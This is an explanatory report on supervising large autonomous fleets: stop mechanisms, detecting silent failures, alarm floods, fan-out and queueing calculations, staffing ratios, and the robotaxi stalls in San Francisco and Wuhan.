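The control system releases a route in sections, and a robot that loses its connection keeps driving to the end of the last section released. Its permission to move is therefore limited by distance rather than time. With 30 metres released, a robot moving at 1.5 metres a second would drive for up to 20 seconds after losing contact. Releasing less of the route at once shortens this time, but the robot may then have to brake whenever the next section arrives late.

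Version 3.0 also has permissions that expire, but they apply to particular areas and manoeuvres, not to all of a robot's work. A robot must ask before it enters a "release" zone, and the control system can set an expiry time on the permission and extend it later. If the permission expires while the robot is inside, the robot stops, continues or leaves, depending on the operator's setting for that zone. The control system can also revoke the permission early, but must treat it as valid until the robot confirms the change.

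A "blocked" zone is simpler, but a robot inside one must stop, so drawing one around a fire would hold the robots next to it. A release zone set to "evacuate" would get them out. However, some robots do not support zones, and a new set of zones takes effect only after the control system has sent it to each robot and then enabled it. An operator who may need to clear an area should prepare the zones in advance.

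To stop robots by version, the control system can use each robot's factsheet, which lists its software and hardware versions, and its state message, which names the maps it is using. It can then find every robot with a faulty map, as long as the reports are up to date.

VDA 5050 has no predefined command for an emergency stop. A robot only reports whether a stop is active and which type it is. Someone must acknowledge a "manual" stop at the robot. A "remote" stop applies to the whole facility, and staff can acknowledge it from a distance. The stop itself has to come through separate safety equipment, which fits the document's statement that it is not a safety standard.

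The difference matters to anyone working near the robots. Some robots have a physical pause button, but depending on how the manufacturer has configured it, a stopPause message from the control system can restart a robot that a worker paused by hand. A pause therefore does not protect someone reaching under a robot.

Mines also have an open interface. The ISO (2024) standard links a surface mine's fleet management system to the system that runs its autonomous trucks, whereas VDA 5050 links the control system to each vehicle. The ISO standard covers dispatch, maps and task assignments.

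### What must work when the network fails

If the network goes down, the centre can no longer send a stop command or count replies. The Western Australian code says that an autonomous mine should be at least as safe as a conventional one even then. The mine therefore needs ways to stop its machines without using the main network.

Local stop buttons are the simplest method, and they work well for a few stray machines but not for a fleet. A crew that needs ten minutes to reach each machine could stop 15 in two and a half hours, but 3,000 would take 500 hours. A portable remote stop covers a wider area. Where a risk assessment shows a need, ISO's 2017 mining standard requires one, separate from the all-stop, that halts every machine within a set range of the person carrying it.

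Onboard timeouts stop machines that have lost contact with their operators. Each machine needs its own timer, a map of suitable stopping places and permission to use them without a remote assistant's approval. Something must also prevent it from restarting, or it can endanger people who approach it. In an incident described by WorkSafe Western Australia, a communications trailer failed and two driverless haul trucks stopped, as the protocol required. Two operators went to recover them manually, and the trucks unexpectedly drove forward as the operators were trying to board.

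A second communications route lets the centre keep control when the main route fails. The second route can be slow, because a stop command or a renewal is only a few bytes long. If each route is down 0.1% of the time and they fail independently, both are down together for about 32 seconds a year. But if 5% of each route's downtime comes from a shared cause, such as a mast or a power supply, they are down together for about 26 minutes a year.

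A second route doesn't help if both routes lead to the same control service and that service has crashed. The operator can run a copy of the service elsewhere, but both copies must have the same record of whether a stop is in force. Otherwise one could withdraw a machine's permission while the other kept renewing it. A backup route can also fail unnoticed if it is never used. Sending every tenth renewal over the second route would reveal a fault within minutes, while the main route is still working.

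## How do operators notice that something is wrong across the fleet?

A stop command is only useful if somebody realises in time that the fleet needs one. Operators learn of problems in two basic ways. In exception-based monitoring, the machine detects a problem and sends a request for help. In continuous monitoring, a person or a program watches for problems that the machine has not reported.

### Waiting for requests or watching all the time

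Waymo's agents use the exception-based method and do not watch its cars continuously. According to the company's letter to Senator Markey, an agent answers a request, usually within seconds, and then returns to a pool to wait for the next one. Tesla's agents also work from a queue of requests and cannot connect to a car whenever they like.

This method directs people's attention to machines that have requested help. If people watched every car instead, and each person could watch ten, a fleet of 3,000 would need 300 people on duty at once, over four times as many as Waymo has. People are also bad at watching for rare events over long periods. In the 1940s, the psychologist Norman Mackworth had people watch a clock hand for rare double jumps, and they missed more of them after the first half-hour than during it.

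The argument for continuous monitoring is that a machine can misread a scene without registering any uncertainty, and so send no request for help, as happened when Waymo cars entered closed freeway lanes. *Action-Conditioned VLM Monitoring for Autonomous Vehicle Semantic Anomalies* (Adejumo, Ankalkope and colleagues, 2026) cites other failures to read a scene correctly: robotaxis that interfered with firefighting, an automated vehicle that passed a school bus's stop signal, and a flooded-road failure that led to a recall of 3,791 vehicles. Hiring more agents to answer requests does not help when a car sends none.

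Lowering the threshold at which the cars request help is useful only when the software registers some uncertainty. Waymo's cars already send requests in situations they could handle alone, and they resolve the vast majority of these requests before an agent replies.

Checking a random sample of the work is a cheaper way to look for errors that machines don't report. *Learning-augmented robotic automation for real-world manufacturing* (2026) describes a robot that solders motors while software checks for foreign objects, wrong cables and bad joints. A worker also inspects the process every 12 to 15 minutes while unloading finished motors. A robotaxi company could review random trips in the same way, but it would find rare errors slowly. Waymo gives about 57,000 rides a day. If one ride in 1,000 contained an unreported error, there would be about 57 such rides a day, and staff who reviewed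 500 random rides a day would find one every two days on average.

### Counting events across the fleet

An operator can also look for patterns that no single machine could detect. The usual measures are the rates of help requests, immobilisations and hard braking, split by place and software version. Waymo already tracks requests by city and time of day to plan its staffing. California's 2026 rules require companies to report immobilisations and hard braking (California DMV, *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit*, 2026), so operators there need to collect much of this data.

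Suppose a fleet normally has 12 immobilisations an hour, and one hour there are 30. The Poisson distribution gives the chance of each possible count when events happen independently at a steady average rate. With 12 expected, the chance of exactly k events is:

P(k) = e⁻¹² × 12ᵏ / k!

The probabilities for counts of 30 and above add up to about 0.0000089, or 1 in 113,000. An operator who checked every hour would see a count that high by chance about once in 13 years.

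That figure is the probability of this many immobilisations if the cars are failing independently at their usual rate, not the probability that the fleet is healthy. A count of 30 is strong evidence against that assumption. One event may have stopped many cars, or something may have raised the risk for all of them. Operators can't tell which from the count alone, but they often can from a map of the stopped cars.

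The test is misleading if immobilisations normally come in clusters. Suppose each blocked street stops three cars, so that 12 stopped cars an hour come from four blocked streets. Thirty stopped cars would then come from ten blocked streets, which would happen by chance in about one hour in 123, or every five days. Operators should check the formula against the fleet's own history before relying on it.

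Splitting the counts makes a small problem easier to find. Say a new software version runs on 10% of the cars and triples their immobilisation rate. Over ten hours the whole fleet would have about 144 immobilisations against an expected 120, and chance alone produces a total that high nearly 2% of the time. The cars with the new version would have 36 against an expected 12, which chance would almost never produce. But every extra count can also raise a false alarm. With 100 separate counts, each averaging 12 an hour, one would reach 30 in an hour by chance about every 47 days.

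Operators also have to adjust the expected number for the amount of driving. If twice as many cars are out on a Saturday night, 24 immobilisations an hour may be normal. They have to adjust it for software changes too. Motional, another robotaxi company, told Senator Markey that unusual stationary obstacles accounted for about 90% of its remote interactions in 2022 but only about 6% by 2026. A baseline from 2022 could hide a large new problem with obstacles.

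Abraham, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens*, applied similar corrections to 75 autonomous vehicle incidents from a public database. They divided the counts by miles driven and adjusted for late reports, which arrived 170 days after the event on average. They concluded that automatic triggers based on counts were inadequate without expert judgement. An operator's own data arrives much sooner and is more complete, so triggers should work better there, although somebody still has to work out what caused any rise in incidents.

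Even good counts miss some of the problems that help requests miss. A car that drives smoothly into a closed lane neither stops nor brakes hard, so it doesn't add to any of these totals.

### Alarm floods

More monitoring produces more alarms, and people can deal with only so many. Process plants have had this problem for decades. Many follow *Alarm Systems*, a guide from EEMUA, an association of companies that use industrial equipment. The guide's fourth edition came out in 2024. The Energy Institute's *Alarm handling* (2011) compares the alarm rates the guide recommends with the rates plants actually had.

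| Alarms per 10 minutes | Recommended | Oil and gas | Petrochemicals | Power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average | 1 | 6 | 9 | 8 |
| Peak | 10 | 220 | 180 | 350 |

The American standard, ISA 18.2, has similar limits, according to Chemical Processing's *How Many Alarms Can an Operator Handle?* An alarm flood is a period in which alarms arrive faster than the operator can manage. IChemE, the chemical engineers' institution, gives the example of a flood that starts when more than ten alarms arrive in ten minutes and ends when the rate falls below five.

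Plants generally accepted these limits before anyone had tested them thoroughly. An industry consortium then paid Louisiana State University to run experiments on a simulated pipeline. Performance was the same at one, two, five and ten alarms per ten minutes, but at 20 the alarms began to queue, according to Control Design's *How to Build a Better Operator*. In later hour-long runs with 25 professional pipeline and refinery operators, serious queues did not form until the rate reached 30, according to *Performance of control room operators in alarm management*. The recommended average of one alarm per ten minutes is therefore well below the rate at which people fall behind. That seems sensible, since operators in a real plant must also find the cause of each alarm and do other work.

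Alarm rates in real emergencies have far exceeded these. Before the 1994 explosion at the Milford Haven refinery in Wales, two operators faced 275 alarms in 11 minutes, or 25 a minute, according to Human Factors 101's *Alarm management*. They had missed liquid building up in a vessel, which eventually overflowed.

A large fleet can produce a flood of alarms on an ordinary day. If each of 3,000 machines raised one alarm a day, the control room would get about 21 every ten minutes. For one person to receive alarms at the recommended average rate, each machine could raise only one every three weeks.

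Presenting alarms better helps operators. In the university's first experiment, grouping alarms by priority improved students' performance by about 40% when 20 alarms arrived every ten minutes, according to Automation World's *Consortium Reports New Findings on Alarm Rates*. A fleet display can also show one alarm, rather than 18, when 18 cars stop in the same district. Waymo told San Francisco officials that it had created a triage-type system for operational problems after the power cut, according to SFCTA's *Autonomous vehicle driving in South of Market*.

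Alarms that switch on and off need particular care. Stanton's *Sorting the Wheat from the Chaff* cites earlier work showing that operators tend to acknowledge such alarms before finding out where they come from. A car that repeatedly requests help and then resolves the problem itself could lead operators into the same habit.

### Programs that look for silent failures

Recent research tries to detect failures that the machine doesn't report. *ARMADA* (Yu, Lv and colleagues, 2025) describes a detector for robot arms that compares each attempt at a task with 50 human demonstrations. If the attempt drifts too far from all of them, the system puts a request in a queue for the next free operator. The team set the alarm threshold using successful attempts from 30 trial runs, then tested it on 30 more for each of four tasks, including folding a towel and hanging up a mug. Accuracy, the average of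 the share of failures caught and the share of successes left alone, averaged nearly 95% across the tasks.

Other results are weaker. *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features* (2026) describes a monitor that reads signals inside the robot's control software. On a task with a stove, it caught 8 of 11 failures and raised a false alarm on 1 of 8 successful attempts. On a task with cups, it caught all 6 attempts that failed at the second cup but none of the 4 that failed at the first, because those 4 stopped before reaching any state that the monitor had learned.

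Adejumo and colleagues built a program to detect when a self-driving car is confidently wrong. It uses a few seconds of video to predict what the car should do, such as stop or continue, then compares that prediction with what the car did. The team tested it on 235 computer-generated clips of odd scenes, such as a stop sign printed on a billboard. It caught 85 of 110 wrong responses, while a simpler program that judged the video in one step caught 59. But it also raised 15 false alarms on the 125 correct responses, compared with 9 for the simpler program.

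In a closely related version of the test, the program caught 65 of 70 needless reactions but only 19 of 40 cases where the car ignored a real hazard, which is usually more dangerous. It took a median of 47 seconds to produce a result, so it could help staff find a faulty software version but could not stop a car from driving into a flood.

False alarms would be an even bigger obstacle in daily use. Most of the clips lasted five seconds, so an hour of driving equals 720 clips. At the test's false-alarm rate of 12%, one car would produce about 86 false alarms an hour. Ordinary streets would probably cause fewer than these deliberately strange scenes, but the rate would still have to be far lower before a whole fleet could use the program.

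Some monitors detect problems by checking whether sensors disagree. *Connected Dependability Cage* (2026) describes a test vehicle with two separate perception programs, one using a camera and the other using lidar, which measures distance with laser light. When the vehicle encountered a poster, the lidar program detected only scattered points and did not label them, and the monitor flagged the mismatch with the camera program's output. This approach needs no human demonstrations, but it fails if both programs make the same mistake.

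Operators also need to monitor the servers behind a fleet, since a fault there can affect every machine. *Self-Adaptive Anomaly Detection with Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback in Connected Vehicles* (2026) describes a system that summarises each server process's recent behaviour in nine statistics and picks one of seven detectors to suit that behaviour. An expert checks the alarms, and the system learns from the corrections.

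Adding detectors covers more kinds of failure, but it can also add false alarms, as *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) warns. The paper pairs a detector for erratic movement with one for steady movement that achieves nothing. If each interrupted 5% of good runs, the two together could interrupt up to 10%.

### Setting the pause threshold in advance

Raising the alarm threshold reduces needless pauses but lets a fault continue for longer. The table uses the earlier example of 12 expected immobilisations an hour, with an operator who checks the count hourly. The last column shows the average time to an alarm if a fault doubled the true rate to 24 an hour.

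| Count that triggers an alarm | False alarms | Average delay after the rate doubles |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 186 a year | 1.2 hours |
| 25 | 6 a year | 2.2 hours |
| 30 | 1 in 13 years | 7.6 hours |

A threshold of 25 looks like a fair compromise for a moderate fault, but a mass stoppage needs a shorter window. At ten times the normal rate, 30 cars would stop within 15 minutes, and the operator should not wait for the hour to end.

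Engineers often detect slow rises with CUSUM, which keeps a running total of how far readings exceed their expected value. According to *Geometric Attractor Monitoring* (2026), such methods assume a steady normal state and give too many false alarms on robots whose work has distinct phases. A fleet with a rush hour poses a similar problem unless the expected value changes with the time of day.

How many false alarms an operator can afford depends on what each one costs. Ahmedt-Aristizabal, Khamis and colleagues (2026), in *RESCUE*, studied this with simulated robot arms. They saved the state of the simulation at intervals during 1,562 attempts and replayed it 128,340 times to compare different responses. For a monitor that stops the robot and restarts the task, the break-even point is:

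affordable false-alarm rate = odds of failure × average saving per failure ÷ cost of a false alarm

In one set of tests, the odds of failure were 0.159, stopping early saved an average of 0.079 resets per failure, and each false alarm added 1.24 resets. The savings could therefore offset the false alarms only if the monitor interrupted no more than 1.0% of good runs, but it interrupted 7.25%. In the main tests, even a detector that caught every failure immediately could interrupt no more than 2.0% to 3.3% of good runs before false alarms outweighed the savings. These limits account only for time and resets. A robotaxi operator can accept far more false alarms, because a missed fault could injure someone.

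A milder response also makes false alarms less disruptive. When the same monitors triggered a short recovery movement instead of a full reset, the added disruption fell by a factor of between 3 and 13. *No Need to Stop the Fleet* (Ogorelysheva, Howar and Chen, 2026) proposes closing off a small part of a warehouse floor around a fault while robots elsewhere keep working. An operator could likewise attach a different command to each threshold, so that 20 immobilisations prompt an analyst to look, 25 stop new trips in the affected area and 30 make the cars there pull over. Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, told Senator Markey that it similarly tracks how busy its remote staff are and will make fewer cars available if necessary.

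The threshold for ordering a pause also has to leave time for the pause to work. Suppose an operator can cope with 60 stuck cars, the number doubles every ten minutes, and a pause takes 20 minutes to have an effect. The operator must then order the pause when only 15 cars are stuck, which may not look like an emergency. *Why is alarm management an issue?*, from Britain's workplace safety regulator, applies the same principle to plant alarms.

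Choosing the number beforehand helps because people in the middle of an incident often hope to keep things running. At Milford Haven, staff tried to keep a unit going when they should have shut it down, according to HSE's *The explosion and fires at the Texaco Refinery, Milford Haven*.

Philip Koopman, an autonomous vehicle safety expert at Carnegie Mellon University, similarly criticised Waymo after its cars blocked streets during the San Francisco power cut. He told Fortune that the company should have suspended service as soon as its vehicles started having issues, and called the episode an "operational management failure". Waymo said in its defence that its cars had successfully crossed more than 7,000 dark traffic signals that day (Carrier Management, 2025).

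Koopman's rule is too strict if it means pausing whenever any car has trouble, since a few cars in a large fleet always do. The rule makes more sense in a power cut, because the operator already knows of a shared cause without a statistical test. A company could decide in advance to stop new trips in the affected districts during any outage above a certain size, even if the number of immobilised cars is still normal. It would lose some trips in outages that its cars could have handled.

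## How many machines can one person supervise?

The answer depends on how often the machines need help, how long the help takes and how long a machine can wait for it. Researchers use the term fan-out for the number of machines one person can supervise before some have to wait. A short formula gives the fan-out for one person in charge of identical machines. In most large fleets, the machines share a pool of staff instead, and a modest rise in requests can lengthen the wait from seconds to many minutes.

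### The fan-out formula

The formula uses two times. Neglect time (NT) is how long a machine works acceptably without attention. Interaction time (IT) is how long a person needs to get it working well again. While one machine works unaided, the person can help NT/IT others. Adding the first machine gives:

fan-out = NT / IT + 1

Crandall, Goodrich and colleagues (2005), in *Validating Human–Robot Interaction Schemes in Multitasking Environments*, derived an upper limit on fan-out, the number of robots one person can supervise, for robots that are identical and do not affect one another. If each robot works alone for 10 minutes and then needs 30 seconds of help, the limit is 10/0.5 + 1, or 21 robots.

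*Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions* (Olsen and Goodrich) reaches the same result from the share of a person's attention each robot takes. In the example, that share is 0.5/10.5, or 4.8%, so 21 robots take up all of the person's time. But *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs* (Cummings and Mitchell, 2008) cites studies in which performance fell significantly once people were busy more than 70% of the time. Keeping below that level, the person could supervise 14 robots.

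Cummings and Mitchell also added waiting time (WT), which is how long a machine in trouble waits before anyone attends to it:

fan-out = NT / (IT + WT) + 1

A 30-second wait lowers the answer from 21 to 10/1 + 1, or 11.

This formula counts the wait as time the person spends, although the person may be helping another machine during it. If the person's attention were the only limit, waiting would slightly raise the number. Each robot would need 30 seconds of help in every 11 minutes, so one person could serve 22. But each of the 22 would stand idle for one minute in every 11. The lower figure of 11 suits an operator who wants to keep the machines working. Cummings and Mitchell offer it as an upper limit, not a forecast.

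### What the experiments found

In *Fan-out*, Olsen and Wood had groups of eight people race to find targets in simulated mazes, with cash prizes for the fastest. Each person had 18 robots, more than anyone could use, and the researchers measured how many were moving on average. They replaced neglect time with activity time, which is how long a robot makes progress after a command. They then divided activity time by interaction time, without adding one. Their first measurements of neglect time had been too high because people often stepped in before a robot got stuck or did not trust it to solve small problems.

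| Type of robot | Average number active, 35% obstacles | Average number active, 22% obstacles |
|---|---|---|
| Stops at an obstacle | 1.5 | 1.8 |
| Bounces off and tries again | 2.9 | 3.4 |
| Plans a route round nearby obstacles | 5.1 | 9.1 |

The same people could run about six times as many robots when the software was better and the maze was easier. Tripling the speed of the simplest robots cut average fan-out from 2.5 to 0.9, because the robots reached the next obstacle sooner. A smaller display, which forced people to scroll, cut the average for the planning robots from 5.1 to 4.0. Fan-out therefore depends on the person, the machine, the screen and the environment, so a figure from one setting may not hold in another.

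Cummings and Mitchell tested 12 people, each of whom supervised four simulated military drones in two 30-minute sessions. The drones flew themselves, but the person supervising them had to change the plan when something unexpected happened. The researchers separated three kinds of delay. Working out and sending a solution took 82 seconds on average, and a drone waited 35 seconds if the person was busy with another. When the person had not noticed that a drone needed help, the average delay was 264 seconds.

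Failure to notice accounted for 63% of the delay in the easier session and 72% in the harder one. Including waiting time lowered the predicted fan-out by 36% to 67%, depending on the software. The drop was 36% with the most automated version, which armed and fired the weapons itself unless the person objected within 30 seconds. The worst results came from a version that suggested schedule changes, because people became absorbed in perfecting the schedule and lost track of the drones. Only three people used each version, so the exact percentages are weak evidence.

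Exception-based monitoring removes much of this delay, because nobody has to spot the problem first, but only for problems the machine detects.

### A pool of staff is a queue

In a large fleet, the next free person usually takes the next request. Suppose 1,000 machines each send two requests an hour, each request takes one minute and 40 people are on duty. The fleet generates 2,000 minutes of work an hour, enough to keep about 33 of the 40 people busy. Each machine receives help 3.3% of the time, which is realistic. Kyle Vogt, then chief executive of the robotaxi company Cruise, said in November 2023 that its cars received remote help 2% to 4% of the time.

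Call centres estimate waits with the Erlang C formula, which Goodall (2024), in *Large-Area Emergency Lockdowns with Automated Driving Systems*, applied to driverless cars. If N people are on duty and the work would keep A of them busy, the chance that a request has to wait is:

P(wait) = X / (X + sum of Aᵏ/k! for k from 0 to N − 1), where X = (Aᴺ/N!) × N/(N − A)

With A at 33.3 and N at 40, about 19% of requests wait, and the average wait across all requests is under two seconds.

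Pooling keeps the wait this short. If each of the 40 people had 25 machines of their own, the average wait would be about two minutes, because one person could have a queue while a colleague had nothing to do. But a person in a pool sees each machine for the first time. Olsen and Wood count switching to a new robot's situation as a separate part of interaction time, so pooled requests may take longer to answer.

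Now suppose something happens that makes each working machine send ten requests an hour.

1. Forty people who take a minute over each request can answer at most 2,400 an hour.
2. A machine that is waiting for help sends no further requests. Only the working machines send them, so W working machines send 10 × W an hour.
3. The system settles when requests arrive as fast as staff can answer them. That happens when 10 × W = 2,400, so W = 240.
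4. The other 760 machines have stopped. Staff are helping 40 of them, and 720 are waiting.
5. At 2,400 answers an hour, the 720 waiting machines represent 0.3 hours of work, so the average wait is 18 minutes.

The queue stops growing only because most of the fleet has stopped working. About half the machines would have stopped within six minutes. Step 2 is easy to overlook, but a calculation without it would keep all 1,000 machines sending requests, so 10,000 would arrive each hour and the queue would grow without limit.

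| Requests per working machine-hour | Machines working | Machines stopped | Average wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 967 | 33 | Under 2 seconds |
| 3 | 800 | 200 | 4 minutes |
| 5 | 480 | 520 | 12 minutes |
| 10 | 240 | 760 | 18 minutes |

All 40 people become fully busy at about 2.5 requests per working machine-hour, only 25% above the normal rate. Average waits would give an operator almost no warning before then, so the share of staff time in use is a better measure. That share is already 83% in normal conditions, and keeping it to the 70% ceiling from the drone studies would require 48 people.

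Longer requests can leave as many machines stopped as more frequent ones. If machines still sent two requests an hour but each took five minutes, 760 would again be stopped, and the average wait would be 90 minutes. An event such as the San Francisco power cut can make requests both longer and more frequent.

Answering the surge without a queue would take at least 143 people, over three times the normal staff. Few operators would pay for that every day, but they could run fewer machines instead. If the operator parked 760 machines early, the remaining 240 would keep about 34 people busy and rarely have to wait for help. About 206 machines would be working at any moment, slightly fewer than the 240 working during the jam, but the 760 idle machines would be parked where the operator chose.

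### Requests that arrive together

These calculations assume that machines ask for help independently. *Beyond Safety Drivers* (Daw, Hampshire and Pender, 2019) studies a remote support centre where requests arrive in batches. In its design, a car that expects difficulty simulates several possible futures and sends them to several people at once. The same mathematics applies when one blocked street stops many cars.

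When requests arrive in batches, the average workload stays the same but the workload varies much more. If requests arrive one at a time, the number of people needed at any moment in the example averages 33.3, with a standard deviation of 5.8. Batching multiplies the variance by (B + 1)/2, where B is the batch size, according to a standard result for random arrivals and handling times. Batches of 20 raise the standard deviation to 18.7. Staffing for two standard deviations above the average would take 45 people without batches and 71 with batches of 20.

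Daw and colleagues concluded that remote support was already far more efficient than putting a safety driver in every car. Goodall's estimate supports this for ordinary days, but it also implies that a large emergency could overwhelm the operators. If driverless cars did all the driving in the United States and needed five minutes of help once every 397 hours, 19,072 remote operators working in shifts could support them all. But Boston alone has about 147,000 vehicles on the road at any moment. If they all needed a remote driver at once in an emergency, the entire national staff could serve only 13% of them.

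The figure of 397 hours is probably far too optimistic for remote assistance. It is based on how often Waymo's test cars disengaged from automatic driving in California in 2018, and today's cars also send requests when they could continue without help. The problem Goodall describes does not depend on that figure, because the number of vehicles on the road is what matters in an emergency.

### Published ratios

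Companies publish few staffing ratios, and each counts something different. The table includes figures from two drone rules and one mine because people sometimes quote such figures as if they were staffing ratios.

| Operator or rule | Date | Number | What it counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo robotaxis | February 2026 | About 43 | All cars in the fleet per agent on duty |
| Cruise robotaxis | November 2023 | 15 to 20 | Driverless cars per remote agent |
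| Pony.ai robotaxis, China | 2025 | 30 | The company's target for cars per remote assistant by the end of that year |
| Meituan delivery drones, China | 2026 | 50 | Drones one person watches |
| US drone rule, Part 107 | In force since 2016 | 1 | Aircraft a pilot may fly at a time without a waiver |
| US drone proposal, Part 108 | August 2025 | 100 | Active aircraft under one delivery permit, however many people supervise them |
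| Roy Hill mine trucks, Australia | 2026 | 78 | Driverless trucks on the site, not trucks per controller |
| Coco sidewalk robots, US | Early 2020s | About 1 | Robots per remote pilot while the pilot was driving |

Even Waymo's figure, the clearest of these, changes with the definition. Waymo reported that its 3,000 cars drove over four million miles a week, or a combined total of about 24,000 miles each hour. If a car in service averages 15 miles an hour, including stops, about 1,600 cars are in service at a time. That is 23 cars per agent, close to Cruise's ratio from just over two years earlier. If the average is 10 miles an hour, the ratio is 34.

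The supervisors' work also differs between companies. Coco's pilots steered the robots, while Waymo's agents answer questions. Meituan's drones fly set routes above the traffic, and a haul truck works on private roads with other staff in the pit. A high ratio of machines to supervisors may mean that the machines rarely need help, that they wait longer for it, or that the company counts field crews separately. A fair comparison of two operators would require the number of machines in service, the requests per hour, the time each request takes and the longest waits.

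### What companies told Senator Markey

Senator Edward J. Markey asked for some of these numbers in letters dated February 2026. None of the seven companies disclosed how often remote staff intervene, according to his office's report, *Remote Back Seat Operators*. Their answers on network delay varied widely. A dash in the table means the report lists no figure.

| Company | Usual one-way delay | Worst case | Can remote staff move the vehicle? |
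|---|---|---|---|
| Aurora | – | – | No |
| May Mobility | 100 to 140 ms | 500 ms | No |
| Motional | 300 ms from the car, 80 ms to it | – | No |
| Nuro | 200 ms | – | No |
| Tesla | – | – | Yes, at up to 10 mph as a last resort |
| Waymo | 150 ms in the US, 250 ms abroad | – | Only by prompting a stopped car to creep at 2 mph |
| Zoox | – | 333 ms | No |

The report cites research suggesting that a delay of 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous, but notes that nobody has established a limit for remote assistance. Tesla's silence on delay matters most because its staff can drive the car. Tesla says in its letter that direct control can begin only when the car is stationary, and that the system checks the connection quality first. For the other companies, the queue probably matters more than the network, because saving a tenth of a second on the connection makes little difference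 to a car that waits 18 minutes for an agent.

The companies replied that remote help is advisory, since the car keeps control and can reject a suggestion. Only Waymo said that requests per mile were falling. It credited better software with a material reduction but gave no figures. It also argued that the raw number of requests is a poor measure of how well the cars drive, because the cars resolve most requests before an agent answers.

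That is a fair objection to counting every request, but a company could publish only the requests that an agent answered. May Mobility said that such metrics could mislead because companies define them differently, which is an argument for a common definition. The workload also may not shrink even if requests per mile fall. If Waymo's fleet grows from 3,000 cars to the planned 20,000 and each car drives as far as before, requests per mile would have to fall by 85% to keep the total number of requests the same.

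Waymo's letter lists ratios of operators to vehicles as confidential, but it gives the number of agents on duty and the size of the fleet. Seventy agents on duty at all times supply 11,760 hours of work a week. Spread over 400,000 weekly rides, that is at most 1.8 minutes of an agent's time per ride. The true figure must be lower, since agents also wait for requests and deal with other incidents.

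### A wrong answer at a school bus

The companies also said that their cars would ignore dangerous advice, but an incident in Austin, Texas, on 12 January 2026 casts doubt on that. An empty Waymo car stopped, as the law requires, for a school bus that was picking up children with its red lights flashing and its stop arms out. The car asked remote assistance whether this was a school bus with active signals. An agent in Novi, Michigan, answered "No", and the car drove past the bus while the stop arms were still out. No crash occurred. This preliminary account comes from *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) by the National Transportation Safety Board, the US accident investigator, which has not yet determined the probable cause.

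The car had behaved correctly until a person intervened, and its ability to reject advice did not help. A car can refuse a suggested path if its sensors detect a cyclist there, but this car had requested a fact that it could not determine itself, so it had much less basis for rejecting the answer.

Senator Markey's office asked whether the agent held a US driving licence and whether network delay was involved. Neither a missing licence nor a delay seems a likely explanation, because Waymo's staff without US licences work in the Philippines and the bus was stationary throughout. The agent may simply have misjudged the situation, as did five other drivers who passed the bus.

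International Business Times' *Waymo's Driverless Cars Have a School Bus Problem* (2026) reports that Austin's school district documented 19 cases of Waymo cars illegally passing stopped school buses. Waymo recalled the software in December 2025. Reuters' *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026) reports that the US road safety regulator opened an inquiry in November 2026 into whether the fix had worked, because most of the reported incidents had happened after it. These reports do not show how many of the cases involved a remote agent.

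Even very accurate staff will make such mistakes when supervising a large fleet. If agents answered one request per ride and got one in 10,000 wrong, Waymo's 57,000 daily rides would produce about six wrong answers a day. Most would do no harm, but a few would involve school buses or emergency scenes.

One remedy is to ask two people. Daw and colleagues point to evidence that answers are more accurate when several workers do the same task. Asking two people about every request would double the load in the 1,000-machine example to 67 people, far more than the 40 on duty. Doing so only for the most dangerous 5% would raise the load from 33 to 35. The car could then stay put unless both people said the signals were off. This would not help if both saw the same unclear picture and made the same mistake.

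### Deciding which machine gets help first

When staff cannot help every machine at once, the order in which they help matters. Suppose that, in the surge to ten requests per working machine-hour, 10% of requests are urgent and the software puts them first. With 40 people each finishing a request a minute, someone becomes free every 1.5 seconds, so an urgent request waits about two seconds. The others wait 20 minutes instead of 18. The number of stopped machines stays at 760, but a car on a railway crossing no longer waits behind hundreds of cars at the kerb. But if the software fails to recognise that the car is on a crossing, the car waits 20 minutes.

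*Fleet-DAgger*, by Hoque, Chen and colleagues (2022), was an early study of how to share human help across a robot fleet. A priority rule assigns a few people to many robots, and the robots learn from each intervention, so they should need less help later. The team tested it with 100 simulated robots, and with four real robot arms and two remote people. The best rule achieved up to 8.8 times as much per unit of human effort as the alternatives. ARMADA, the 2025 robot-arm system that detects failures and queues requests for the next free operator, follows the same approach.

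*FleetAgent* (2026) proposes software that reads a short message about what each vehicle plans to do, so vehicles need not stream video all the time. The software explains the situation to the operator and scores how urgently the vehicle needs help. This could help operators understand a new scene faster. Because the software assesses vehicles continuously, it might also identify some that need help but have not asked for it. But a score based on a vehicle's own message could repeat the vehicle's mistakes.

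Poor communications make sharing harder. In *MoRoCo* (2025), a system for several operators and a group of robots, a robot can request a quick confirmation or direct help. Any operator can confirm, but the confirmation counts only once it reaches the robot. A request for direct help includes the robot's position and an estimate of how long it will need an operator. Robotaxi operators could use the same information to keep a five-minute problem from delaying a series of ten-second questions.

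When a machine needs physical help, the person also has to be in the right place. *When Hospital Robots Ask Staff for Help* (2026) simulates robots that carry specimens, medicines and supplies but need staff to load and unload them. In one set of tests, the hospital divides 496 hours of staff time a day between porters and workers posted at the busiest points. Staffing three posts around the clock takes 72 of those hours, as much as nine porters working eight-hour shifts. Those posts can serve only 6% of requests if the robot needs a posted worker at both ends of the trip, or 23% if it needs one only at the destination. A box where the robot can leave its load removes the need for a person at the destination.

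People who share robots as a team may be more effective when they work below their maximum capacity. Whetten, Goodrich and Guo found evidence of this in an experiment and a simulation. An organization that treats unused staff time as waste may therefore perform worse on ordinary days and lack the spare capacity it needs for a surge.

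## Why did robotaxi fleets stall in San Francisco and Wuhan?

During a power cut in San Francisco, Waymo's cars sent requests for help faster than its staff could answer them, and many cars blocked streets while they waited. In Wuhan, at least 100 cars run by Apollo Go, the robotaxi service of the Chinese technology company Baidu, stopped one evening and blocked streets. Police suspected a system failure. Measures that would have helped in one city might have done little in the other.

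### San Francisco, 20 December 2025

A fire at a substation owned by the utility PG&E cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco on a Saturday afternoon. Most of the times below come from Waymo's (2026) filing with the California Public Utilities Commission on 30 January. The start time of the main outage comes from PG&E, as Smart Cities Dive reported. The text messages come from Mass Transit's *CA: Inside Daniel Lurie's handling of Waymo crisis* (2026), a reprint of a San Francisco Chronicle story.

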